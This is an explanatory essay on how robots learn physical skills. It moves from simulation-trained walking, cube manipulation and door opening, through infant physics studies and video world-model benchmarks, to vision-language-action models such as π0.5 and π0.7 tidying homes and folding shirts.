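Walking suits this method well. The most complicated thing to simulate is the robot itself, and its builders know its dimensions, weights and motors. The ground can be a hard surface with some bumps and friction. The score is also easy to write, because the simulator tracks exactly how fast the robot is moving and whether it has fallen. Small errors are often harmless. If a foot lands 2 cm from the ideal spot, the body sways a bit more, and the next step, perhaps half a second later, can correct it. Atkeson and colleagues had noted that quick steps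 are in some ways easier than slow ones for this reason. Stairs allow less correction, because a misplaced foot may miss the stair altogether.

### A hand that solved a Rubik's Cube

OpenAI tried much the same method on a robot hand. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a policy entirely in simulation to manipulate the cube with five fingers. An existing software library computed which faces to turn, the part people find hard. The policy only had to learn to carry out the moves, by flipping the cube over in the hand and rotating its top face without dropping it.

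That took about 13,000 years of simulated experience, gathered over several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. Training began in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand. A program then widened the range of a property, such as friction or mass, whenever the policy did well at the edge of the current range, and narrowed it when the policy did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² (it is 9.8 on Earth), and the heaviest simulated cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

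The policy had a memory, which it seems to have used to adapt to whichever environment it was in. In simulation, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds each. A small second network could usually predict from the memory's contents alone whether the cube was larger than average.

The team measured the effect of randomisation on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to one requested orientation after another, and counted successes in a row up to a maximum of 50. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. Policies trained with automatically widened ranges did better on the real hand, averaging 13.3 after the same amount of training and 32 after much more.

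The team tested the hand on a cube scramble that takes 26 quarter turns to solve, the most that any scramble can need. The best policy solved it in 2 out of 10 attempts and got at least halfway, equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 turns, in 6 out of 10. The full sequence has 43 moves, including flips, and dropping the cube ended the attempt, so a 20 per cent success rate corresponds to about 96 per cent for each move, if all moves are equally risky.

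Those results depended on sensors inside the cube that measured the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the policy got halfway in 2 out of 10 attempts and never finished. The hand also worked inside a cage of cameras, with a separate system tracking its fingertips. The set-up was also delicate. After the team changed the hand and the simulation, a block-turning policy from its earlier project fell from an average of 18.8 orientations in a row to 4.

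The policy was surprisingly robust, and could still make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe. But all this effort had produced a policy for only one object, which is probably why the method did not spread to everyday handling at the time. A kitchen contains hundreds of objects, and each kind would have needed a simulated model and a task with a score.

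### Why contact is hard to simulate

A walking foot touches the ground briefly, while a hand may hold an object in several places at once for minutes. The friction at each place affects how the object moves. The forces are also hard to infer from positions, since two fingers can hold a mug gently or squeeze it hard without moving it.

Simulators often handle contact by letting objects overlap slightly and pushing them apart. OpenAI's simulator did this with a model of the cube that had 26 pieces and 66 separate ways of moving. Akkaya and colleagues relied on randomisation rather than trying to match the real cube's friction exactly. A modest error in a contact force makes a walking robot sway a little differently, but the same relative error in a grasp can decide whether the object slips. Tight fits are worse, because a fraction of a millimetre can determine whether a plug slides into its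 socket or jams.

Soft objects are also hard to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid mug, but a towel can bend anywhere, so a simulator may have to track thousands of points on it. Any of these points can touch any other as the towel folds. The result also depends on how the fabric stretches, bends and rubs against itself, and nobody has measured these properties for most towels. Engineers can randomise them too, but this only helps if the simulation is already roughly right.

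### Doors in 2025 and 2026

A door is easier to simulate than a towel because it is stiff and turns on fixed hinges, but going through one requires both walking and handling. Calvert chose doors as his main test because the robot has to approach at the right angle, work the handle and open a panel that a spring may be pushing shut, then keep its balance while walking through. Robots take longer with pull doors than push doors because they have to stay out of the way of the swinging panel. In 2025, one roboticist included a self-closing door in a set of household tasks for robots.

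Calvert describes a 2024 project in which Zhang and colleagues used simulation to train a four-legged robot with an arm to open and walk through a spring-loaded door. It got through in all 20 attempts from the pull side and 18 of 20 from the push side. In both failures, the robot caught on parts of the door frame that were missing from the simulation. The robot relied on outside equipment or printed markers to locate the handle and doorway.

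DoorMan, which Xue and colleagues presented in 2025, needs no such help. They trained it in three steps:

- A first policy learned to open simulated doors by reinforcement learning, using exact information about the door that a real robot would not have.
- A second policy learned to copy the first one from simulated camera images.
- The second policy then practised further by reinforcement learning, so that it could do more than imitate.

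On a real humanoid, DoorMan succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts across three kinds of door (push lever, pull lever and push bar). It took 15.4 seconds on average, less than expert operators took when controlling the same robot remotely. This is much faster than the 2015 times, and the result shows that a policy for handling objects can be trained in simulation and work on a real robot. But the policy ran on a desktop computer, so the robot could not work without a connection to it.

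In Calvert's own system, people assemble each behaviour from actions such as "grasp the handle" and adjust it on the robot. The robot's fastest trip through a door took 14 seconds. In 2026 one humanoid opened a laboratory door 32 times in a row, and another opened a push door 11 times in a row and a pull door 12 times. These tests stopped once the door was open. Calvert did not repeat the full walk through the doorway because the robot's walking was still unreliable and could have damaged the hardware. In an earlier test with three doors in a row, the robot got through two in 48 seconds but fell after opening the third.

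A new door also meant more work for a person. An expert needed just under two hours to build a behaviour for a push door from scratch. When the team adapted an existing behaviour to its break room door, it spent most of the time retuning the opening motion and the footsteps. If a door differed too much from those DoorMan had practised on, its designers would probably have to change the simulation and retrain it.

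Simulated training is also starting to work for other large, stiff objects. Calvert describes Sumo, a 2026 system in which a planner steers a learned walking policy. With it, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot can set a tyre upright and drag a crowd barrier. A humanoid using Sumo has opened doors only in simulation.

### What humanoids can do in 2026

Humanoids now run, dance, kickbox and do backflips. Atlas can move irregular items from one bin to another while a person uses a hockey stick to interfere. Quanta Magazine asked Kuindersma and Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, whether their robots could handle any staircase or doorway. Hurst answered "Not reliably," and Kuindersma did not think the problem was totally solved.

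Both of them linked the remaining difficulty to force. A learned policy usually outputs target positions for the joints, and the force on an object is a side effect. Older robots often controlled force directly by making the arm behave as if a spring were attached to it. For example, a robot with a spring of 200 newtons per metre can write on a whiteboard by aiming for a point 2 cm behind the surface, which presses the marker against the board with about 4 newtons. This works even if the board is a few millimetres from where the robot expects it. But engineers have to know the task well enough to choose the spring.

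Moving slowly is another way to limit the force. This is partly why Atlas moves like a gymnast when it touches only the floor, but very slowly when it handles car parts. Roboticists disagree about what should come next. Pulkit Agrawal at MIT is training humanoids in simulation to yield to forces. His colleague Russ Tedrake thinks the hardware is already very capable, since it does well when a person controls it remotely, and favours training large models on much more data.

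### Why the backflip came first

In November 2017, when engineers still built most humanoid control by hand, Boston Dynamics released a video of its robot Atlas doing a backflip. Nearly everyone can open an unfamiliar door, but few people can do a backflip. For robots the backflip was easier, even though both tasks use the same body.

A robot doing a backflip mostly has to control its own body. If the jump raises its centre of mass by half a metre, it has about 0.64 seconds in the air to turn over. It touches nothing during that time, so its rotation depends on the push-off and on how tightly it tucks in its limbs. Engineers can measure everything they need beforehand and have the robot practise on the same flat floor as often as they like. A robot with powerful enough motors also doesn't have to overcome fear or build up strength, as people do.

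Opening an unfamiliar door depends largely on things outside the robot. It may not know which way the door opens, how far the handle turns or how strong the spring is until it tries. If the handle slips from its grasp, the robot has to notice and try again, and if it pulls too hard it can pull itself over. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild AI, made a similar point at a conference in December 2025. He showed a video of his company's robot skipping along a pavement and pointed out that it was interacting only with the ground (Gordon, 2025, *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*).

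The comparison is a little unfair to robots, because the backflip is rehearsed and the door could be any door in the world. Opening the same laboratory door 32 times is closer to repeating a backflip on the same floor, and robots can do both. Videos of acrobatics also don't show how many attempts failed. People easily open doors they have never seen before, and robots are still worse at this. Pathak expects robots to spread first in industry and in places like hotels and hospitals, and only later in private homes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves*).

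## Predicting what objects will do

People can open doors they have never seen partly because they already know roughly how doors behave. Babies start to acquire this kind of knowledge months before they can walk. Babies can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look at events. In the violation-of-expectation method, an experimenter shows a baby a physically possible event and a similar but impossible one. Babies tend to look longer at things that are new or odd, so a longer look at the impossible event suggests that they expected something else.

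In 1985 the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested what five-month-olds expect of hidden objects. Each baby watched a flat screen, hinged along its bottom edge, swing back and forth through a half-circle until the baby lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the experimenters secretly removed the box and the screen swung all the way down, as if through it. Babies looked longer at the impossible event, even though it was the same full swing that had bored them. They seemed to expect the hidden box to still exist and to block the screen. Baillargeon reported the same result in 1987 at four and a half months, and in some babies of three and a half months.

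Some researchers dispute this reading. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues showed babies of five and a half months the events without boring them first. The babies looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box was in the way, so they may have just liked watching more movement. Experiments with different set-ups also suggest that young babies expect hidden objects to keep existing, but psychologists still argue about how much babies know at three or four months.

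Babies also can't use most of what they seem to know. Until about eight months, a baby who has just watched someone hide a toy under a cloth usually won't lift the cloth to get it. In a study that Neil Berthier and colleagues published in 2000, a ball rolled down a ramp behind a panel with four doors, and a wall stopped it behind one of them. The children could see the top of the wall above the panel, but most of those under three did little better than chance at choosing the right door.

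### Writing the knowledge down

Early AI researchers hoped to give machines this knowledge as sentences. In *The Naive Physics Manifesto* (1979), the computer scientist Patrick Hayes proposed writing a large part of everyday physics in formal logic and deciding later how a program would use it. He started with liquids, which are hard to describe because they have no fixed shape and can split and merge, so he described the space that a liquid fills, such as the inside of a cup. "The coffee in the cup" is then whatever liquid is in that space, even if someone tops it up.

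Cyc was the largest attempt of this kind. By 2017 its staff had spent more than a thousand person-years on it and entered about 25 million rules and facts, roughly a quarter of what they had once expected to need. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it didn't give robots everyday skills.

One obstacle is the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every condition an ordinary action depends on. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, illustrated it in 1980 with a rowboat. A program might have a rule that a person can cross a river in a rowboat. But the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Someone can always add another condition, such as that the hull has no hole or that the owner has not chained the boat to a tree.

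McCarthy's solution was to let the program assume that the only obstacles are those it can infer from the facts it has been given. People make much the same assumption when they step into a boat, but they also notice when water starts to collect around their feet. A program that has only sentences cannot detect the leak, so it will keep the assumption until someone types in a correction.

The logic also fit everyday reasoning badly. In 1987 Drew McDermott, who had supported the project, argued that very little of this reasoning consists of deduction from axioms.

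### Spotting impossible events

Many researchers now train models on video instead, so that nobody has to write the rules, and test them with a version of the psychologists' method. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 short videos made with a game engine. Each scene has four versions, two possible and two impossible. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. In the possible versions, it hits a brick and changes course, or rolls straight on when there is no brick. In the impossible versions, it passes through the brick, or changes course when there is no brick. Each path is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't tell from the ball's path alone whether a video is possible. The scenes also hide objects for part of the time, sometimes by moving the camera, so the model has to remember what was there.

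The team asked language models directly whether each video was plausible. For models that predict video, they used prediction error in the way psychologists use looking time. The model sees part of a video and predicts the next part, and the error should be larger when something impossible happens. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The table compares results on the most difficult part of IntPhys 2, for which Meta keeps the answers private, with results on the original IntPhys, which had simpler scenes:

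| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA (predicts video) | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 (predicts video) | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (predicts video) | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (language model) | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o (language model) | not tested | 53.2% |
| People | not tested | 92.4% |

V-JEPA scored nearly perfectly on the older test but not on realistic scenes with moving cameras. The human score is a majority vote of three people, which raises it slightly, but far too little to explain the gap.

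In 2026 researchers looked for physical knowledge inside the video models by training a small classifier to tell possible videos from impossible ones using only a model's internal activity. On IntPhys 2, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports scores between about 55 and 68 per cent for every model, and models built to generate video did about as well as those built to analyse it. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78 per cent for V-JEPA 2 with one type of classifier but only 41 per cent with a simpler one. Its scores differ by multiples of about two points, which suggests the test had only about fifty items. These results aren't directly comparable with the table, since the classifiers learned from labelled examples. They suggest that the models contain some information about what is possible, but that it is hard to extract.

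None of these results covers the newest language models, which may do much better. *TriPhysBench* (2026), a test of physics questions from November 2026, provides more recent but still partial evidence. The best of its six models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had a mean correctness score of about 0.50. Five of the six did worse on questions that depend on a measurement than on questions that depend on physical knowledge, by 17.4 points in Gemini's case. GPT-5.5 did best on the measurement questions, but both it and Gemini 3.6 Flash already have successors.

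### Predicting the rest of a video

Predicting what will happen is harder than recognising that something impossible has happened. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested how well video models predict, using a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, or a kettlebell dropped on a pillow. A video model gets the opening of each scene, as either a three-second clip or a single picture, and generates the next five seconds. The researchers compare its video with the real one.

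Three of the four measures compare where things move in the real and generated videos. For the simplest one, the researchers divide the area where something moved in both videos by the area where something moved in either. If the two moving areas are the same size and half of each overlaps the other, the result is one third. The fourth measure compares the videos pixel by pixel.

Even a perfect model couldn't match the real video exactly, because the same experiment never turns out quite the same way twice, as with Goldberg's bottle. The team therefore filmed each experiment twice and set 100 per cent at the level of agreement between the two takes. If the takes overlapped by 0.8, for example, a model with an overlap of one third would score about 42 per cent on that measure.

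The best model at release scored 29.5 per cent, and the models that made the most realistic-looking videos were not the ones that got the physics right. Motamed and colleagues set out two views of whether a model could learn physics this way. One is that predicting the next frame well requires understanding, such as knowing that things fall and that juice colours water. The other is that a model that only watches can't intervene, as a child does by pushing a toy and seeing what happens, so it has to work out causes from things that merely happen together. The low score doesn't show which view is right, since a larger model might learn more from the same kind of video, and the models did get some of the experiments right.

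*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos had unclear descriptions. One said that a tennis ball would roll towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate its speed, so a model couldn't know whether the ball would reach the duck. In 59 videos, something unrelated to the experiment also moved and affected the score. The team corrected these problems and tested six newer video generators on the old and new versions. Most scores rose, but the ranking changed a lot, with Wan 2.2 falling from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last. OpenAI's Sora 2 also did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so even a score for a named model can go out of date.

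### Choosing a movement by imagining its result

A model that predicts what will happen next, called a world model, can help a robot choose what to do if its predictions take the robot's own movements into account. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one of the clearest tests of this idea. The researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict them. The network turns each picture into a long list of numbers that describes what is in it, and predicts those numbers rather than the pixels.

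The network could now predict video, but it had not been trained on the effects of a robot's movements. So the researchers added a second network and trained it on about 62 hours of recordings of people remotely controlling a robot arm, including failed attempts. This second network predicts the description of the next picture from the current picture and a movement of the gripper.

A person sets the task by giving the robot a picture of the result they want. The robot then looks for the movement a that makes this quantity as small as possible:

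$$E(a) = \lVert P(a; s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here z describes the current picture, s is the position of the gripper, P is the network's prediction of what the camera will show after the movement, and z_g describes the picture of the goal. The double bars stand for the sum of the differences between the two lists of numbers. The program tries 800 random movements in the model, keeps the ones that come closest to the goal, and generates 800 more that resemble them. After ten rounds the robot makes the best movement it has found, takes a new picture and starts again.

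The team tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, without any further training. They compared it with Octo, a model that outputs movements directly instead of predicting their results, after training Octo further on recordings from the same collection. Each figure in the table is an average over 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
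|---|---|---|
| Move the empty gripper to a target | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup it is already holding | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box it is already holding | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 65% | 10% |

This is a strong result for 62 hours of robot data, although 20 attempts is a small number. Both models could move an empty gripper to a target, but they differed once the robot had to handle an object. Oddly, the robot did better at picking up a box and moving it than at just grasping one, possibly because in the longer task it also got pictures of two intermediate stages, including one of the object in its grip.

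The researchers describe three limits. They had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Over longer sequences, prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially, so the robot can't plan far ahead. Someone also has to give the robot a picture of the goal, which is impractical in a home, where asking for a cup would be easier.

The system is also slow. Choosing each movement took 16 seconds, and a pick-and-place task had 18 movements, so planning alone took almost five minutes. When the team tried the same method with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, choosing each movement took four minutes, and the robot never managed to pick up and move either object.

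### Video models that output movements

Another approach avoids the search by further training a video-generating model to output the robot's movements along with the video it predicts. Researchers at Nvidia called this a world action model and introduced one, DreamZero, in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). In tests on real robots, DreamZero generalised to new tasks and places more than twice as well as the best models that had learned from images, text and robot movements. This is probably because ordinary video shows many more kinds of motion than robot recordings do, and predicting video lets the model use that variety.

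Members of that team then founded a company, Dream Labs, which released a model, Dream-1, in October 2026. Customers connect a robot with two arms and two-fingered grippers, and the model controls it over the internet from $3 an hour. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) states that the model needs no recordings from the customer's robot. The company's videos show it folding a shirt, hanging a mug on a hook, putting an egg into a carton, and controlling the PR2, a research robot first released 18 years earlier. The clips are sped up three to eight times. Because they are selected, they show that the model can do a task but not how often it succeeds. Dream Labs describes the ability to control unfamiliar robots as "early signs".

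Dream-1 had an average task score of 59 per cent in the company's own evaluation, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), which warns that a benchmark score is not a success rate in a real factory or home. Yicai also reports that Dream-1 doesn't handle walking, hands with several fingers or control of the whole body. It outputs where the grippers should go but doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, so it can fail near obstacles or when a joint reaches the end of its range. Dream Labs offers to train the model further on a few demonstrations when it can't do a task on its own.

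Praxis-1, which the video company Runway released on 30 September 2026, works in a similar way. It takes camera images, the robot's state and a description of the task, and outputs movements. Anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware. Runway makes a more modest claim about new robots, saying that learning from video gives the model "a head start" but that it still needs fine-tuning for each new type.

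Runway also uses a different video model, GWM-Robotics, to compare policies without running them on a real robot. The model generates video of what would follow from a policy's actions, and people can see whether the task succeeded. In *accelerating robot policy evaluation*, Runway checked whether this ranks policies in the right order, not whether it predicts how often each one will succeed, and tested only one type of arm working at a table. Video prediction may therefore help engineers choose the better of two policies before it can show whether either is reliable enough to use.

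Robots can also gain this knowledge without learning from video. By November 2026, general language models held the top two places in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every model designed for robots.

### Forces, timing and the robot's own errors

Video shows where objects go but not how hard anything is pressing on them. V-JEPA 2 describes each movement with seven numbers, which cover the gripper's change in position, its rotation and how far it opens or closes, but not force. The model could correctly predict that closing the gripper and lifting will raise a mug, and the robot could still drop the mug because it was wet. Training on more video won't fix this unless the force leaves some visible trace, such as a paper cup starting to buckle. Robots can measure force, but YouTube videos of people don't include those measurements.

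Speed matters too. A robot can take 16 seconds to choose its next movement when a cup is standing on a table, but not when the cup is slipping out of its grip. V-JEPA 2 learned about robot movements from recordings with only four frames a second, so a wet mug could slip out of the gripper between frames. DreamZero updates its movements about seven times a second, but the roughly 140 milliseconds between updates is still about twice as long as a person's fingers take to react to a slip. A faster, lower-level control program using touch or force sensors could handle the slip without waiting for the video model.

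A prediction about a movement is also useful only if the robot makes that movement. V-JEPA 2 had to work out from the camera picture which direction was "forward" for the arm, often with the arm's base out of view, and its estimates could be quite wrong. In one reaching test, the correct movement was 10 cm, but the model rated one of about 5 cm as best. The robot still got within 4 cm of its targets because it took a new picture after every movement and corrected its course. This works well while the gripper is moving through empty space, but near a cup, an error of a few centimetres can knock the cup over before the robot takes its next picture.

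## Tidying a home the robot has never seen

V-JEPA 2 controlled a robot that moved cups and boxes in laboratories absent from the model's training data. The robot always worked at a table, though, and someone first gave it a picture of the desired result. A robot tidying a stranger's kitchen has no such picture and no information about where things belong. Roboticists call such a setting an open world, because nobody can list its objects and events in advance.

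Suppose a family goes out and leaves a robot to clear up after dinner. The drawers may have knobs, bars or a groove under the front edge, and each needs a different grip. The robot will also find types of object it has never handled, perhaps a garlic press. In *π0.5*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out that some skills carry over easily. A robot that has picked up plates in many kitchens can usually pick one up in the next. But to work out which object on the counter is the drying rack, it has to know what kitchens are usually like.

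The robot may also have to decide what belongs to whom. A jumper on a chair may be dirty, or its owner may be about to put it on, and a camera image can't show which. A guest helping to tidy up would ask. Most tests avoid the problem by specifying the task, for example putting the dishes in the sink.

The same kitchen can also be harder to tidy on some days than on others. A plate fits almost anywhere in an empty dishwasher, but a nearly full one may have only one gap, or none until the robot moves a bowl. Amazon's stowing robot failed more often when it had to push things aside first.

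A household robot needs transfer, which means success with homes, objects, tasks or robots that were not in its training data. Without it, a company would have to send people to record examples in each customer's home, and send them back whenever the family bought new pans or moved the furniture. Researchers call an attempt "zero-shot" if the robot had no training examples of that task or setting.

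### Vision-language-action models

Physical Intelligence and several of its competitors start with a model that has already learned something about homes from the internet. It has been trained on images and text, and can answer questions such as where the sponge is in a photograph. Engineers then train it on robot recordings until it also outputs movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Google DeepMind's RT-2 made the approach widely known in 2023.

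The model receives the latest camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction in words. The robots that run π0.5 have two arms with two-fingered grippers, a wheeled base and a body that moves up and down. They carry four cameras, including one on each wrist. For each step, the model outputs 18 or 19 numbers as targets for the twelve arm joints, the two grippers, the speed of the base and the position of the body. Simple controllers then drive the motors towards these targets. No separate program plans a path or checks for collisions, and none of the inputs measures touch.

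Engineers train VLAs mainly by imitation learning. They look for the weights θ that give

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\right]$$

Here o is what the robot senses at time t, ℓ is the instruction and a is the sequence of movements the person made next. The model π assigns a probability to every possible sequence, and training raises the average probability of the recorded ones.

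The output is a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, because a large network is too slow to compute every movement separately. In π0.5, a chunk has 50 steps and lasts one second. Its successor, π0.7, usually carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before it computes a new chunk from new pictures. Most of its robots run at 50 steps a second, so the arm gets a new target every 20 milliseconds but a new chunk only two or three times a second. Like DreamZero, π0.7 would therefore respond to a slipping mug more slowly than a person's fingers do.

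### Two ways to represent a movement

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. RT-2 treats movements the same way. It describes each movement with a few numbers, such as how far the gripper moves forward, and divides the range of each number into 256 steps. If the range is 20 cm, one step is about 0.8 mm. The model writes out a movement as it would write a short sentence. This makes training simple, because web pages and robot recordings become the same kind of data.

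The drawback is that this is slow, because the model has to produce the tokens one after another. The largest version of RT-2 managed only one to three movements a second. A one-second chunk for the π0.5 robots contains at least 900 numbers. Physical Intelligence's FAST method compresses a chunk before turning it into tokens, but producing them is still slower than ideal for controlling a robot.

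Flow matching avoids the wait by producing the whole chunk at once. In training, a program takes a recorded movement a, draws a random number ω and mixes them:

$$x_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega$$

where τ lies between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the recorded movement). The network receives the mixture, along with τ, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference a − ω. If the recorded movement of a joint is 3 degrees and the random number is −1, the mixture at τ = 0.25 is 0, and the right answer is 4. To control the robot, the program starts from fresh noise and moves a little way along the predicted difference several times. In this example, ten steps of 0.4 lead from −1 to 3. π0.5 uses ten steps and π0.7 uses five, and they apply to all 50 movements in the chunk together.

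Starting from noise also helps when there are several good ways to do something. If half of the people recording examples reached around the left side of a milk jug and half around the right, a network that could only output the average would send the arm into the jug. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left and others to the right. A model that outputs tokens can do this too, because it picks one option from a list of probabilities, so the main advantage of flow matching over tokens is speed.

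Black and colleagues use both methods. They first train the model on tokens, which takes much less computing, and then add a smaller network, the action expert, which learns to produce movements by flow matching. The main network has about 2 billion weights and the action expert has 300 million.

### Getting knowledge from the web to the arm

A VLA starts with weights from the image-and-text model, so the parts of the network that learned to recognise a funnel in web photographs also process the robot's camera images. Engineers can help preserve this knowledge by mixing captioned pictures and questions about pictures into the later training. Given the instruction "clean the bedroom", π0.5 first writes the next small step, such as "pick up pillow", and then computes the movements for that step. The part that computes the movements doesn't receive the original instruction. Knowledge of what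 bedrooms look like can therefore affect the choice of step, even if nothing on the web describes how to move the gripper.

Black and colleagues tested how much the web data contributed. They put five objects on a kitchen counter and told the robot to move one of them. The right object was always further away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly about 20 per cent of the time. One version of the test used types of object missing from the robot recordings, including a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. Physical Intelligence reports that in that version the full model chose the right object 94 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for a model trained without the web data. With familiar types of object, both models scored 86 per cent.

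Recordings of other robots mattered even more. When the researchers left out recordings from arms fixed in place in many different homes, the share of correct choices among unfamiliar objects fell to 33 per cent. On whole household tasks, leaving out the web data made no statistically significant difference, but leaving out either of the two main sets of recordings from other robots made the results much worse. The web data seems to have mainly helped the robot know what things are, while the robot recordings helped it handle them.

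Robot training can also damage the knowledge it is supposed to use. Training sends each error backwards through the network and adjusts the weights that contributed to it. A new action expert starts with random weights, so its early errors are large and mostly unrelated to objects such as cups or drawers. If these errors reach the part of the network that learned from the web, they can overwrite what it learned. The robot may then move smoothly but ignore its instructions.

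*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses a remedy called knowledge insulation. The action expert can use everything the larger network computes, but its errors don't pass back into that network. The larger network learns about movement only by predicting movement tokens, which is similar to predicting words.

A model can also fail to follow instructions because its training recordings are too uniform. In Physical Intelligence's data, people moved food from the fridge to the microwave but never back. When Ai and colleagues asked models to do the reverse, earlier ones struggled because they tended to repeat the usual sequence. π0.7 succeeded with help from another model that drew pictures of what the cameras should show a few seconds later. That model had learned from a huge number of web images, so it could draw food going back into a fridge even though no robot had recorded it.

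### π0.5 in new homes

Black and colleagues trained π0.5 on several kinds of data:

- about 400 hours of recordings of two-armed robots on wheels doing chores in about 100 homes
- recordings from arms fixed to a surface, which are lighter, so people could take them to a wider range of homes
- laboratory recordings of many types of robot doing tasks such as folding shirts and grinding coffee beans
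- labels that people wrote for the stages of each recorded task
- web images with captions, questions and answers, or the locations of objects
- sessions in which an expert told the robot each next step in words and the robot carried it out

Only the first item shows household tasks being done by the kind of robot they tested, and it made up 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training.

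They then took the robots to three real homes and set up imitation kitchens and bedrooms for controlled comparisons. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket and, in the imitation rooms, make a bed. The training data included these tasks but not the homes or objects. Many of the tests in real homes lasted two to five minutes, and the model worked out the steps from one short instruction. The team reported that the robots succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home.

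The scores measure task progress, which is the average share of a task's steps that a robot completes. For example, a robot clearing four dishes gets a point for each dish it picks up and another for each one it puts in the sink. If it picks up all four but drops two on the floor, it scores 75 per cent without finishing the task. Task progress is usually higher than the success rate, which counts only finished tasks.

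In the most informative experiment, the team trained separate models on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 homes. Each model trained on the same number of different examples, so any improvement came from variety and not from extra data. Average scores in the imitation rooms generally rose with the number of homes. The robots also got better at picking out the object a person named, but they improved more slowly on types of object missing from the data.

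The team also trained a model on recordings from the test rooms along with the other kinds of data. It scored about the same as the model trained on 104 other locations. A model trained only on the recordings from the test rooms did much worse.

If these results are right, unfamiliar rooms were no longer the main reason the robots failed at these four tasks, because training in those rooms didn't remove the failures. But each model had only about 40 attempts, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

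Many of the remaining failures involved handling objects or seeing them. The robot struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard for it to open. When it wiped up a spill, its own arm could hide the spill from the cameras. It also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. The model retained too little information to do jobs that depend on what is stored in another room.

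General knowledge of kitchens was not enough to choose the steps well. When GPT-4, a language model from 2023, chose the steps and π0.5 carried out the movements, the robot did worse than under any other arrangement the team tried. GPT-4 had a description of the task and a list of common steps, but nobody had trained it on what the robot could do. π0.5 did better when it chose its own steps than when a human expert chose them.

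### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, has about 5 billion weights and learned from a wider mixture of data, including videos of people doing tasks and recordings of robots failing. Failures would normally teach a model bad habits. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, the program asks for a fast attempt of quality 5 without mistakes.

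The team tested the labels on laundry by training models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the recordings, and on all of them. With labels, the models kept improving as the team added poorer recordings. Without labels, adding them could make the model worse.

Ai and colleagues then tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Each of 14 scenarios consisted of three to six instructions in a row, such as moving items, using furniture or cleaning up spills. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 or the intermediate version, π0.6, which Physical Intelligence had also fine-tuned on set household tasks.

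The shirt-folding experiment tested transfer to a different robot. Most of the folding examples came from small, light arms. The team asked the model to fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and normally used for industrial work. The model's training data had no recordings of these arms folding laundry. People controlling the small arms often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it, but the model kept the big arms' grippers pointing straight down, which suits their shape better.

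For comparison, ten experienced operators tried to fold a shirt by controlling the UR5e arms remotely. They had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, but none had folded a shirt with these arms before.

| | Success rate | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |
| Operators on their first attempt | 80.6% | 90.9% |

This is strong evidence of transfer between robots, and towels and shirts are among the hardest objects to simulate. But the people were also operating unfamiliar arms by remote control. Almost any of them could fold a shirt by hand without failing, so the result shows that the model can compete with people using the same awkward tool.

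The model also did some short tasks for which the team had collected no robot data, such as wiping a pair of headphones and scooping rice into a cooker. Longer tasks needed coaching at first. The robot couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could when a person guided it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained another part of the system on those instructions, without recording any new arm movements, so that the robot could do the task alone.

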